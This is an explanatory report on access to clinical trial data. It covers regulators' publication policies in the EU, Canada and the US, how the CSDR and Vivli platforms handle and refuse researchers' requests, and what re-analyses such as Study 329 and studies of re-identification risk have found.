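Everything EMA has published under Policy 0070 belongs to its first phase, which covers clinical reports. In the second phase, the agency was supposed to find the best way to make patient-level data available. In October 2024, EMA said, without giving a reason, that phase 2 had not entered into force and that it would consider implementing it only "at a later stage".

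Earlier documents suggest two reasons why EMA postponed the second phase of its policy, the publication of patient-level data. Ranson wrote in 2015 that the agency had not yet resolved difficulties over personal data. The second reason is practical. EMA said in the policy that it would first have to settle how companies would submit patient-level data for its own scientific review, and that it would not ask for data just to publish them. Companies have traditionally submitted study reports, with some patient listings in PDF files, but not the datasets that statisticians use, so the agency doesn't have those datasets to publish.

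EMA may start to collect patient-level datasets routinely. It has run a pilot in which companies volunteered to submit datasets so that it could find out whether analysing them led to faster and better decisions. EU regulators' data steering group has since called the pilot successful, in a document from EMA. According to Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*, the agency already has the legal right to ask companies for such data. Routine collection would remove the practical obstacle to the second phase, but not the concerns about privacy.

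Meanwhile, people can ask for the patient-level data that EMA does hold, because the 2001 law covers any document. The agency says it regularly receives requests for the patient listings attached to study reports, and that it anonymises the listings before releasing them. A reviewer could use such a listing to check whether the same complaint appears under different names for different patients. But turning thousands of PDF pages into a dataset would take a lot of work, and heavy anonymisation might remove details the reviewer needs.

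### Canada and the United States

Canada's regulator, Health Canada, used to require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement before it would show them unpublished trial reports. Peter Doshi, one of the Tamiflu reviewers, refused to sign one when he asked for reports on Tamiflu, Relenza and human papillomavirus vaccines. He sued, and in July 2018 Canada's Federal Court found the requirement unreasonable.

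Canada changed its regulations in March 2019. Clinical information in a drug application now stops being confidential once Health Canada has approved or refused the drug, or the company has withdrawn the application. The exceptions are information the company did not use to support the application and descriptions of tests or methods that only the company uses. Health Canada publishes reports on new drugs online and accepts requests for those on older drugs. As in Europe, it does not publish individual patient records.

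Canada's regulations don't let a company keep an ordinary trial result secret on the grounds that publication would help a competitor. The EU test does, at least in principle. In practice the two systems produce similar documents. EMA and Health Canada have begun a pilot in which one agency reviews a company's redactions and both publish the result.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far more data than EMA. Companies routinely send it patient-level datasets, which its statisticians re-analyse. The FDA publishes its own, often detailed, reviews of the drugs it approves, but it usually withholds the companies' study reports and datasets. Its regulations allow it to release the full safety and effectiveness data in a few situations, such as when a company has abandoned a drug or a generic version could be approved.

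American law also makes it easier for a company to claim secrecy. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts generally asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about shops that accept food stamps. A company now needs to show only that it customarily keeps the information private, at least if the government has assured it of privacy. A 2016 amendment requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but judges have disagreed about how it applies to commercial information. The arthritis company would have a much better chance of keeping the kidney table secret in the United States than in the European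 Union.

In 2018 the FDA invited companies to join a voluntary pilot in which it would publish parts of their study reports after approval. It wanted up to nine drugs but got one, Janssen's prostate cancer drug Erleada, and ended the pilot in 2020. Requests for FDA documents can take years. When a group of doctors and scientists sued for the files on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, the FDA offered to process 500 pages a month. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered it to process 55,000 a month.

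In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of the letters in which it tells companies why it can't yet approve a drug. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Investors and patients can use the letters to check what a company has said about a rejection. The letters describe the FDA's objections but don't include the trial data behind them, so publishing them did little to make study reports or patient-level data more accessible.

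### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which entered into force on 26 March 2025, is the first EU law to impose a general duty to make patient-level trial data available for reuse. Most of its rules on reuse, which the regulation calls secondary use, apply from March 2029, but those on clinical trial data apply from 26 March 2031. The trial data rules cover trials that have ended, and sponsors of ongoing trials can share data voluntarily.

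Each EU country must set up at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides on applications to use data. Companies and institutions that hold trial data will have to describe each dataset for a public catalogue. An applicant who finds a useful dataset asks the access body for a permit. If the body grants it, the holder normally has three months to hand over the data. The applicant then works inside a secure computer system and can take out only results that don't identify anyone. Holders who obstruct this process can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

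This looks a lot like the managed access that companies offered in 2013, except that a public authority decides who gets access. Companies can also apply for each other's data, and the authority can't refuse them simply because they are competitors. The permitted purposes include scientific research that develops new products, as long as it is meant to benefit patients, health professionals or others who use health care.

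The regulation requires holders to make data available even if the data are protected by trade secrets, intellectual property or regulatory data exclusivity. A company has to point out which parts need protection and explain why. The access body then decides what measures to take, such as requiring the applicant to sign a contract with the company. It must refuse access if no such measure can adequately reduce a serious risk to the company's rights. Either side can complain about the decision.

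Patients can opt out of having their data reused, which could make trials harder to check. If 30 of the 600 arthritis patients opted out, an outside statistician might not be able to reproduce the published result, and wouldn't know whether the cause was the missing patients or a mistake by the company. Sponsors usually know patients only by a code, so it is not yet clear how they would act on an opt-out.

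Companies and access bodies will probably disagree most about what counts as a serious risk. In 2031, the rival with a similar arthritis tablet could apply for the trial's dataset to find out which patients respond. The company would object that this is the most valuable thing it learned from the trial. A contract could forbid the rival to submit the data to a regulator or to patent a test based on them, but the rival's scientists would still know that the tablet does almost nothing for people with poor kidneys. An access body that considered this a serious risk would have to refuse, and if it took the same view of every rival, it would shut out competitors much as the industry's principles did. If it followed EMA's approach to published reports, it would allow other companies to learn from such a result.

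## Who gets the data? How the shared platforms decide

Until the European rules on trial data apply in 2031, researchers who want a company's patient-level data mostly have to go through platforms that companies joined voluntarily. Two of the main ones are ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) and Vivli. Both have given hundreds of research teams access to data, but they let a company turn down a request before an independent panel sees it, and several companies' terms let them refuse anyone who might help a competitor.

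### From GSK's site to Vivli

GSK opened the first company website for requests for patient-level trial data in May 2013. It had received 16 requests by the end of November, according to CPhI Online's *GSK adds detailed clinical trial data to multi-sponsor request system*. On 2 January 2014 the software company ideaPoint launched CSDR, a shared site for GSK, Roche, Sanofi, Boehringer Ingelheim and ViiV Healthcare. GSK moved more than 450 studies to it (GSK, 2014), and the panel that had reviewed requests for GSK's data began reviewing requests for the other companies' data too.

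CSDR's *Advancing Human Healthcare Through Accessible Trial Data and Analytics* (2020) explains that the companies designed CSDR around the industry's 2013 principles. By the end of 2016 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, was managing the review of proposals. In April 2018 Wellcome and three other funders joined CSDR so that academics could list their own trials there. Academics added only two trials in the first year and 16 in the second.

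In January 2015, the Institute of Medicine called for the release of data within six months of the article's publication and recommended that independent panels, including members of the public, review requests. A summary in Pink Sheet's *Vivli Nonprofit Hopes To Be One-Stop Shop For Clinical Trial Data* pointed out that the Institute had no authority to enforce these recommendations and had left "many loopholes", so the report might change little. GSK's deadline today is also six months, but it runs from publication or approval, whichever comes later. If the article on the arthritis trial appeared in June 2024 and regulators approved the tablet in March 2026, the Institute's deadline would fall in December 2024 and GSK's in September 2026.

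Vivli opened in July 2018 as a non-profit "neutral broker" between the organisations that supply data and the researchers who use them. Its members included the drug companies Pfizer, AbbVie and GSK (Southey, 2018, *PhRMA-backed data sharing platform looks to engage with CROs, sponsors*). GSK executives had asked for a host of this kind in 2013.

Most of CSDR's companies now use Vivli. At least 11 of the 12 companies in CSDR's 2022 table of enquiries have contributed data to Vivli, and Eisai may be the exception. GSK's *Our Commitment to Data Sharing* (2025) directs all new requests to Vivli, as the company has done since 2023. Sanofi's *Principles on clinical study transparency* also sends researchers there, and Bayer no longer accepts requests through CSDR. Novartis lists its studies on both sites, according to its entry in Vivli's *Our Members*.

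In 2026 CSDR still displayed terms for Novartis and the Japanese company Chugai, but its public count of proposals stops in April 2024, and it is unclear whether it still handles new requests. Proposals had already fallen from 105 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a year between March 2020 and April 2024.

### One request through CSDR

An academic who wants to know whether the arthritis tablet works in patients with poor kidney function would first look for the trial on CSDR's list, and the company decides what goes on it. CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details* for GSK require that regulators have approved the drug for the use studied, or that GSK has stopped developing it for every use. A company with this rule that gave up on the tablet for arthritis but kept testing it for gout would not have to list the arthritis trial. Other companies have different exclusions. For example, Chugai leaves out trials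 with fewer than 50 patients, according to its *Sponsor Specific Details* on CSDR.

If the trial is on the list, the academic submits a proposal. The panel's secretariat checks that she has filled in the form, that her team includes a qualified statistician and that she plans to publish. The secretariat sends the proposal back if anything is missing.

The company then reviews the proposal. According to CSDR's *Review of Requests*, it checks whether patients' consent covers the research, whether the data are available, and whether the analysis will run on the secure system. At GSK and Novartis, consent generally limits outsiders to studying the same drug or disease as the original trial. The kidney question would pass, but a study of how often people miss hospital appointments might not. The company can also refuse a proposal that competes with an article it plans to publish, which could easily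 happen with a subgroup analysis like this one.

Some companies can also veto a proposal because of a conflict of interest or an "actual or potential competitive risk". CSDR's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025) allows this only in exceptional circumstances and before the panel reviews the proposal, and it requires the site to publish the company's justification.

The panel has a chair and three members, with expertise in statistics, trials and ethics as well as a lay perspective. They have 30 days to consider the scientific case, the methods, the team's qualifications, the plan to publish and any conflicts of interest. If they disagree, the chair decides. Companies cannot overturn the decision, and the academic cannot appeal against it.

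This gives the panel real power over the proposals that reach it, but it can't approve a proposal that a company has already declined. Companies also pay the panel members, through an agreement with ideaPoint's parent company, Anaqua. This is a less important limit, since payment doesn't make reviewers biased and CSDR requires companies to disclose it.

Once the panel approves, the academic's university and the company sign a contract. CSDR's *Data Sharing Agreement* bars researchers from downloading the data and requires them to report any safety concern to the company and to regulators. The industry's principles had left both conditions optional. The academic then analyses the records inside the secure system and submits an article to a journal. GSK warns that anonymising the data may prevent researchers from fully replicating the company's analyses, so a small discrepancy with the published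 result wouldn't necessarily mean the company had made a mistake.

For proposals submitted in 2021, the checks by the secretariat and the company took an average of two months, the panel's review took one month, and contracts took another 1.4 months, according to CSDR's *Metrics* (2024). The four proposals for which CSDR gives a total time took an average of 5.5 months from submission to access.

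### The same request through Vivli

On Vivli, the academic can request trials from several companies with one form. Vivli checks that the form is complete and forwards it to each company, which considers whether it can supply the data and whether the request fits its policy. An "approving entity", a scientific panel or Vivli's own independent panel then reviews the request's scientific merit, according to Vivli's *Data Request Process Overview*.

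Vivli's independent panel works much like CSDR's, with a chair and three members, 30 days for each review, and decisions that companies cannot overturn. However, according to Vivli's *Independent Review Panel Charter* (2025), the panel reviews requests only for companies that choose to use it, and some companies may decline requests that don't meet their own published criteria.

If Pfizer rejects a request on scientific merit, it must forward the request and its reasons to an independent panel, which makes the final decision, according to the company's *Data Requests*. This rule covers only refusals on scientific merit, so it does not apply when Pfizer decides that a trial falls outside its sharing policy.

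| Step | Who can stop the request on CSDR | Who can stop it on Vivli |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | The company, by not listing the trial | The company, by not listing the trial |
| Form check | The secretariat, which returns incomplete proposals | Vivli, which checks that the form is complete |
| Company check | The company | Each company, for its own trials |
| Scientific review | The independent panel | The independent panel or another reviewer, depending on the company |
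| Contract | The company or the researcher's institution | The company or the researcher's institution |

Approved researchers normally work in Vivli's secure system but can download data with permission, according to Vivli's *Data Request Overview*. GSK and Pfizer give access for 12 months, which Pfizer may extend. CSDR advertised in 2020 that researchers could use its workspace for as long as their research required.

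Companies can also give up the decision. Since 2014, Johnson & Johnson has let the Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA) decide who may use the company's drug trial data. This removes a conflict of interest, since the company that ran a trial no longer judges the people who want to check it. But a comparison of platforms by Vivli's director, Rebecca Li, shows that YODA still assesses scientific merit and conflicts of interest, and restricts commercial or legal use of the data. A rival company would therefore have trouble getting the data even where the sponsor had no say.

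### What became of 757 proposals

CSDR received 757 proposals between May 2013 and April 2024. Its figures show where each of them stopped.

| Stage | Proposals that passed | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat and company checks | 593 of 757 | 134 withdrawn or abandoned, 26 refused, 4 in progress |
| Independent panel | 484 of 593 | 91 rejected or sent back for resubmission, 17 withdrawn or abandoned, 1 in progress |
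| Contract | 384 of 484 | 60 withdrawn or abandoned, 4 in which the researcher rejected the terms, 36 in progress |
| Data preparation | 374 of 384 | 7 withdrawn or abandoned, 3 in progress |

Data became available to researchers in about half of all cases, and 129 proposals had led to a publication. That number could still grow, because 162 of the 374 teams still had access to the data. In 24 cases, CSDR had received no publication 18 months after access ended.

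The panel rejected more proposals than the companies did, which is evidence against the suspicion that companies blocked research they disliked. Of the 26 refusals at the first stage, only two involved a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. But researchers gave up on 218 proposals before getting data, nearly twice the total of 117 refusals. Some may have lost their funding or found another dataset, and others may have quit because of the delays or because a company's questions suggested that it would refuse. CSDR's totals don't distinguish between these cases.

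Researchers also requested trials from multiple companies less often than the scientific case for pooling data would suggest. CSDR first allowed such requests in January 2014, and 135 of the 735 proposals submitted after that involved more than one sponsor.

Much of the selection took place before anyone wrote a proposal. Researchers could ask companies about trials that were not on CSDR's list, and by September 2022 they had done so for 1,791 studies. Companies refused 1,034 of these, or 58%. They decided without the independent panel, and approval usually meant only that the researcher could submit a proposal.

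Refusal rates for unlisted studies varied widely by company. GSK refused 86 of the 303 that researchers asked about (28%), Novartis 298 of 487 (61%) and Eisai 61 of 67 (91%). Because these figures count studies rather than researchers, one researcher with a long list could change a company's rate a lot. The figures can't be compared directly with the 117 refused proposals, since one proposal can cover many studies.

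Companies had legitimate reasons to refuse some of these enquiries. They might have sold the drug to another company, or never had the records in electronic form. Chugai warns that it may turn down requests for older studies because of the cost of retrieving and anonymising the data. Still, the low number of refusals on CSDR applies mainly to trials that companies were already willing to share.

### What Vivli's figures show

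Vivli has grown much larger than CSDR. It had led to 126 published findings by November 2022, according to *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (Borfitz, 2022). By 1 October 2026, Vivli (2026) counted 646 publications. It had received 2,233 requests by then and listed 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn by the researcher.

An approval rate is hard to calculate from these numbers because the categories overlap. Together with the 228 requests in progress and the 104 awaiting revisions, they add up to 2,532, which is 299 more than Vivli received. This may be because several companies can answer the same request differently. Approvals are 47% of all requests submitted, but 79% of approvals and denials combined. The true rate depends largely on why researchers withdrew so many requests. As with CSDR, outsiders cannot tell how many of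 those researchers expected a refusal.

Vivli does publish reasons for denials, which makes it more open than the industry's principles required. The list that Vivli (2026) published in April has 275 entries for refused requests, each for one company's answer to one request. They fall into these groups:

| Reason for refusal | Entries |
|---|---|
| Legal, contractual or consent limits, including data the company has no authority to share | 95 |
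| Data not collected, unavailable or unsuitable for the proposal | 54 |
| Outside the company's sharing policy | 40 |
| Conflict with the company's own publication plans | 25 |
| Commercial or litigious aim | 19 |
| Conflict of interest and competitive risk | 15 |
| Ongoing regulatory or business activities | 14 |
| Risk of identifying a patient | 10 |
| Other | 3 |

The risk of identifying a patient accounts for only 10 entries, although companies had cited privacy as a reason to keep control of the data. That count may understate the role of privacy, since companies leave many rare-disease trials off the list and patients' consent forms explain some entries in the first group.

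In 74 of the 95 entries in that group, companies cited legal, contractual or consent terms that prevent further sharing. Roche accounts for 39 of the 74, and most of them are recent, judging by their request numbers. A US Justice Department rule on sending Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern", which include China, may have contributed. GSK declines requests from people covered by the rule, and Vivli's *2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes the platform helping its members comply. But Vivli's list doesn't identify the legal obstacle in each case, so the rule's effect is uncertain.

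The reason "outside the company's sharing policy" can also hide an important choice. Pfizer gave this reason for refusing to share three studies with researchers who wanted to predict how children and adolescents with depression respond to antidepressants. Vivli's list gives no further explanation, but in other cases Pfizer withheld trials because neither the US nor the EU had approved the drug for the condition studied. If that was the reason here too, Pfizer's policy withheld the same kind of evidence that New York accused GSK of suppressing in 2004.

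Companies' publication plans account for 25 entries, ten of them from Boehringer Ingelheim. The researchers who run a trial may deserve the first chance to write about it. But an outsider whose question overlaps with the company's plans may have to wait until the company publishes its own answer, and a company could also cite such plans to delay an awkward analysis.

### Where competitors stand

GSK's terms for competitors are stricter than those of some companies that followed its lead. It "will not" provide data for a commercial purpose or where it sees an actual or potential competitive risk. Novartis and Sanofi use similar words about competitive risk in CSDR's *Sponsor Specific Details*, but only for "exceptional circumstances". GSK also refuses data to anyone who is building an AI model as the basis for a commercial product, or who won't release the model and its code openly.

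A company can easily claim a "potential" risk on the platforms because it doesn't have to identify a specific harm. It does have to identify one when it objects to the European Medicines Agency's release of a report.

One refusal on Vivli's list closely resembles the case of the rival with a similar arthritis tablet. Someone asked GSK for data from a trial of an experimental compound, GSK256073, to "speed up clinical development of novel gout therapy". GSK refused because the aim was commercial or litigious. Eichler's group at the European regulator had hoped shared data would help with this kind of work.

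Another proposal, "Identifying Subgroups of Patients with Improved Outcomes in Clinical Trials", had the same aim as the kidney analysis. GSK refused access to 71 studies, saying the aim was commercial or litigious, and Bayer refused access to four because it considered the data unsuitable. Six companies received a proposal to speed up trials with data from electronic health records. Five of them, including GSK and Bayer, called it commercial or litigious and withheld a total of 36 studies. The sixth, Biogen, said its study had not collected the requested data.

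Companies can give different reasons for refusing the same proposal, so the 34 entries in which they cited a commercial aim or competitive risk are only a rough measure of how often competition matters. Some of those proposals may have had commercial aims that would also worry patients, such as selling a product based on their records. A company could also refuse a rival under its general sharing policy, and competition would not appear in the entry.

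The published rules may also have kept rivals from applying to CSDR, since a drug company that reads the terms has little reason to spend weeks on a proposal it expects to lose. Companies would then seldom need the veto, so the fact that CSDR had only two refusals doesn't prove that they rarely object to competitors.

Together, the rules and refusals support the view that companies limited their concession to researchers who didn't threaten their business. Academics can get data, often with an independent panel's approval, and have published hundreds of articles using it. Rivals mostly can't, except through separate arrangements such as the pools of control-arm data, so patient-level data have not become precompetitive, despite the number of studies Vivli lists. This doesn't prove that companies opened their data in order to keep rivals out, because a company that shared for scientific reasons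 might still have wanted to protect itself.

The competitor rules can affect academics as well. AbbVie made six of the 15 refusals for conflict of interest and competitive risk. One was for a study of delayed response to Humira in Crohn's disease, and another was for a study of how body mass index affects the response to AbbVie's drug upadacitinib in the same disease. AbbVie refused a later request to study much the same question in inflammatory bowel disease, the group of conditions that includes Crohn's, because it competed with the company's publication plans. Vivli's list gives the titles of these proposals but not the submitters' names, so outsiders can't tell whether AbbVie was turning away a rival or a university doctor.

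## Has reuse brought the benefits and harms predicted?

Supporters of sharing predicted that outsiders would check published results and make new discoveries. Companies predicted that sharing would cause false alarms, expose patients' identities and reduce investment. So far outsiders have corrected some important results and made some useful findings, but they seldom use shared data to check results, and they still can't get the data on many widely used drugs. Little harm has been documented, but competitors have had so little access that the companies' main fear is almost untested.

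### Study 329, fourteen years later

The best-known check was on Study 329, GSK's trial of paroxetine in adolescents. For eight weeks, 275 depressed patients aged 12 to 18 received paroxetine, a placebo or imipramine, an older antidepressant. A 2001 journal article presented paroxetine as safe and effective for adolescents.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed the trial according to its own protocol, which specified two main outcomes. On the first, a depression scale from 0 to 52, patients' scores fell by an average of 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was 1.6 points, and the protocol had set 4 points as a meaningful difference. On the second, the share of patients who responded, the figures were 67% on paroxetine and 55% on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant.

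The article's significant results all came from four outcomes that the protocol didn't mention. According to GSK's study report, these outcomes were in an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. The re-analysts repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never got it.

The re-analysts' efficacy numbers matched those in GSK's study report, which the company had already put online with the protocol. A careful reader of those documents could therefore have challenged the article's claim of efficacy without the patient-level dataset.

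The side effects took more work. This is how many patients had suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, according to each source:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| GSK's study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Re-analysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The article and the study report mostly labelled these events "emotional lability". The re-analysts coded the investigators' original wording without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and also counted events that occurred while patients were coming off the drug. They put the rate on paroxetine at 12%, compared with 5% in the article. In both analyses, this was about five times the rate on placebo. Some of the classifications were judgement calls, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other choices would produce different figures.

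The re-analysts took the counts in the table from the study report, whose appendices list side effects patient by patient. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* instead credits the case report forms with making this recoding possible. The forms showed that some side effects had gone missing before the company wrote the report. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team read, the forms recorded 159 side effects and the appendix 136. Of the 23 missing events, 12 were psychiatric.

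GSK gave the team access to the forms for all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop. Reading them this way was so slow that one person did nearly all of it and covered 93 patients. Those forms were missing at least 1,000 pages.

Companies had warned about hostile re-analysis, and two members of this team had worked for the plaintiffs in lawsuits against GSK. David Healy had been an expert witness in cases over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyse GSK documents in a class action over Study 329. However, the team got GSK's approval for its analysis plan and posted its data tables and code for others to check. GSK stood by the 2001 article, saying it reflected its authors' "honestly-held views".

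The re-analysis did not lead to a retraction. The journal added an expression of concern only in 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued its owner and its publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit, which sought a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

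### One dataset, two teams

Medtronic, an American device company, sells rhBMP-2, a bone-growing protein that surgeons use to fuse vertebrae. From 2006, researchers reported side effects that earlier studies had missed, and in 2011 Senate investigators looked into Medtronic's influence on the published evidence. They found that the company had been heavily involved in drafting and editing articles by doctors it paid as consultants, according to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*.

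That August, Medtronic agreed to give its data to YODA, the Yale project that later took over decisions on access to Johnson & Johnson's trial data. YODA passed records on 2,091 patients from 17 trials to two review teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. The teams had the same aims and data, and neither saw the other's methods or results until both had published in June 2013.

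*Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* (Low, Ross and colleagues, 2017) compares the two reviews' results. A figure above 1 means the outcome was more common with the protein than in the control group.

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25) for all operations combined | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for one type of operation, 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) for another |
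| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that the protein improved fusion but reduced pain too little to matter to patients. Oregon found no proven advantage over a bone graft and thought it hard to say when surgeons should use the protein.

The teams disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Oregon's second estimate for fusion, 1.16, is slightly higher than York's 1.14. Oregon's result isn't statistically significant because it analysed each type of operation separately, which left 637 patients in that comparison, while York pooled 1,078. Both choices are defensible, because pooling gives a more precise answer if the protein works equally well in every operation but hides the difference if it doesn't.

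The two estimates of cancer risk at 48 months are almost the same, and neither is statistically significant. Only the Oregon team reported a 24-month estimate, which is significant and alarming, but the team urged caution because the cancers were of different kinds.

The companies were therefore right that an outsider's choices can make results from the same records more or less frightening. But because two teams had the data, readers could see that the cancer warning depended on the time point. Researchers from Yale and both review centres helped write the comparison, so they had some stake in finding the exercise worthwhile, but the published estimates support their point.

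### Results mostly hold up, when anyone can check them

Study 329 and the Medtronic trials were controversial before anyone re-analysed them, so they don't show how often ordinary trial results are wrong. Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues asked for the data from 37 trials published in the *BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, which require authors to share data, and tried to reproduce each trial's main result (*Data sharing and reanalysis of randomized controlled trials in leading biomedical journals*, 2018).

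Researchers who tried to re-analyse 37 trials got usable data for 17 of them (46%). They had hoped for more than 80%. They fully reproduced 14 of the 17 and found errors in two others. The remaining article described its methods too vaguely for anyone to repeat the analysis. None of the re-analyses reversed a trial's conclusion.

This is reassuring, but researchers who are confident in their results may be more willing to share, so the 20 trials without usable data could be worse. Most teams also sent datasets that were ready for analysis, so the re-analysis would reproduce any error made earlier, when someone copied or coded the patients' records. The side effects missing from GSK's study report were errors of this kind. The findings also apply more to universities than to drug companies, since 26 of the 37 trials had no industry funding.

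Checks of academic trials can also find larger problems. STAR\*D, a large American trial of depression treatments, has influenced how doctors choose the next drug when the first one fails. Xu, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint *Restoring STAR\*D* that the trial's main publications departed from the planned analysis. Earlier re-analyses had found lower remission rates than those publications reported, with only 3.1% to 8.4% of patients in sustained remission after 12 months. Several of the researchers who did those re-analyses have now examined the part of the trial in which patients added a second drug.

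The review *The academic impact of Open Science* cites evidence that researchers rarely reuse shared data to replicate the original study. They have little incentive to, because confirming a published result takes months and rarely advances a career, and work on a new question is easier to publish. Sharing data can still deter careless or dishonest reporting, since a sponsor doesn't know which trials someone will check, but nobody has measured that effect.

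### Which diabetes drug for which patient?

Most reuse aims at new findings, and research on type 2 diabetes shows what patient-level data add. After metformin, the usual first drug, doctors can choose among several drug classes that lower blood sugar. Trials report how well each class works on average, but a doctor can't tell from an average which one suits a particular patient.

Suppose half the patients in a trial are under 60, and two drugs each lower a blood-sugar measure by 10 units on average. Drug A lowers it by 13 units in the younger patients and 7 in the older ones, while drug B lowers it by 9 in the younger patients and 11 in the older ones. The trial report shows no difference between the drugs, but if doctors gave A to the younger patients and B to the older ones, the average fall would be 12. Actual models for matching patients to drugs use several traits at once, so they need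 each patient's traits alongside that patient's result.

*Comparison of causal forest and regression-based approaches to evaluate treatment effect heterogeneity* pooled YODA data from two trials that compared canagliflozin with sitagliptin, which belongs to a different drug class. The researchers built two models for choosing between the drugs, one using regression and the other using a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for groups of patients in whom the effect of treatment differs. They then tested how well each model chose, using routine medical records. Because the trials had assigned the drugs at random, doctors' preferences did not distort the comparisons the models learned from.

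Another team modelled the choice between two newer classes, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, without data from such trials. Doctors had chosen each patient's drug, so patients on one drug might have differed from those on the other in ways the records didn't show. In *Phenotype-based targeted treatment of SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists*, the team says that randomised trial data would have strengthened its case. Few trials had compared the two classes directly, and the team knew of none whose data were available for sharing.

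According to *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine*, a model published in the *Lancet* in 2025 predicts how much each of five drug classes would lower a patient's blood sugar after 12 months, and doctors can use it online. Dennis and colleagues, who developed the model, favour traits that clinics already record, such as age, weight and kidney function, so that patients need no expensive tests.

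This is close to what Eichler's group at the European regulator had hoped for in 2013. But the work also used routine medical records, which cover many more patients and more of the drugs they take. Researchers needed trial data mainly to make sure that the differences they saw came from the drugs.

### The cancer trials that nobody could request

New findings from reuse depend on which trials' data researchers can request. In *Audit of Data Sharing by Pharmaceutical Companies for Anticancer Medicines*, Modi, Abuhelwa and colleagues (2022) checked whether independent researchers could apply for patient-level data from the 304 industry trials behind 115 cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and mid-2021. Companies had publicly stated the eligibility of only 64 trials, so the team had to ask about the other 240.

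Researchers could apply for data from 136 of the 304 trials (45%). Those 136 had enrolled more than 70,000 patients, and the other 168 had enrolled more than 85,000. A 2018 audit had found that data were available for only 15% of trials two years after publication, and for none of the cancer trials in its sample. The two audits chose their trials differently, but access had probably improved a lot.

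| Trials | Share that researchers could apply for |
|---|---|
| Company belongs to PhRMA or EFPIA | 48% |
| Company belongs to neither | 26% |
| Company shares through an outside platform | 54% |
| Company handles requests itself | 32% |
| Company has no set process | 10% |
| Drug is among the ten best-selling cancer drugs | 35% |
| Other cancer drugs | 49% |
| Results on the drug's label for under 3 years | 29% |
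| Results on the label for 3 to 7 years | 52% |
| Results on the label for over 7 years | 74% |

Members of the two industry associations did better than other companies, which suggests that the 2013 principles had some effect. But members also tend to be larger, and large companies can more easily afford to prepare data. GSK, which opened the first company website for such requests, made available fewer than 10% of its cancer trials in the sample.

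For 89 of the 168 ineligible trials, the company said the study was still running. Cancer trials often follow patients for years after the main result to see how long they live, and a company can reasonably worry that early release would disturb that follow-up. But regulators and doctors use the main result before follow-up ends. For 109 of the 115 drugs, the label included results from a trial whose follow-up was not yet due to end. Outside researchers are therefore least able to examine a cancer drug in its first years on the market, when doctors have the least experience with it.

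Nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, all among the ten best-selling cancer drugs, had the worst coverage. Researchers could apply for data from fewer than 10% of these drugs' trials. Companies may have released more of the data since the audit, but Modi's team expected data from about half of the 89 unfinished trials to remain unavailable two years later.

Pfizer's and Moderna's policies also delayed access to COVID-19 vaccine trial data until the trials had ended, even though governments were already giving the vaccines to whole populations. In October 2023, *A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* found that researchers still couldn't access much of the patient-level data behind the vaccines' approval. The European regulator had published study reports on the vaccines by then, but outside researchers couldn't recount the cases from these summaries.

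### Has anyone identified a patient?

There seems to be no published case of someone identifying a participant from data supplied by one of the main trial platforms, but there is still reason for care. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications*, which describes how one drug company protects trial participants, warns that people have re-identified individuals in several seemingly anonymous datasets, and that the risk grows when someone can combine trial data with health records or social media.

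Some trial data are still poorly anonymised. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, obtained 70 supposedly anonymous datasets, 31 open to almost anyone and 39 under managed access. Seven contained direct identifiers such as dates of birth or patients' initials, and six of these were open. Naudet's team had found dates of birth in three of the 19 datasets it received. None of the researchers who refused to share data with that team had given privacy as a reason.

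Rodriguez and colleagues also measured the extent to which ordinary details could identify patients. They grouped the patients in each dataset by details such as age, sex and race. Someone looking for a patient in a group of ten has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right record, but is certain to pick the right one if the patient is alone in the group. Besides the seven datasets with direct identifiers, 56 had at least one patient with a unique combination of details.

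Making participants' details less precise only slowly reduces the risk of identifying them. In one trial of 240 people, every participant had a unique combination of details. When the researchers rounded age, height and weight into bands of 10 units, the participants fell into 123 groups, and bands of 20 produced 52. At least one person still had a unique combination, and with age bands that wide an analyst could learn little about how a drug's effect changes with age.

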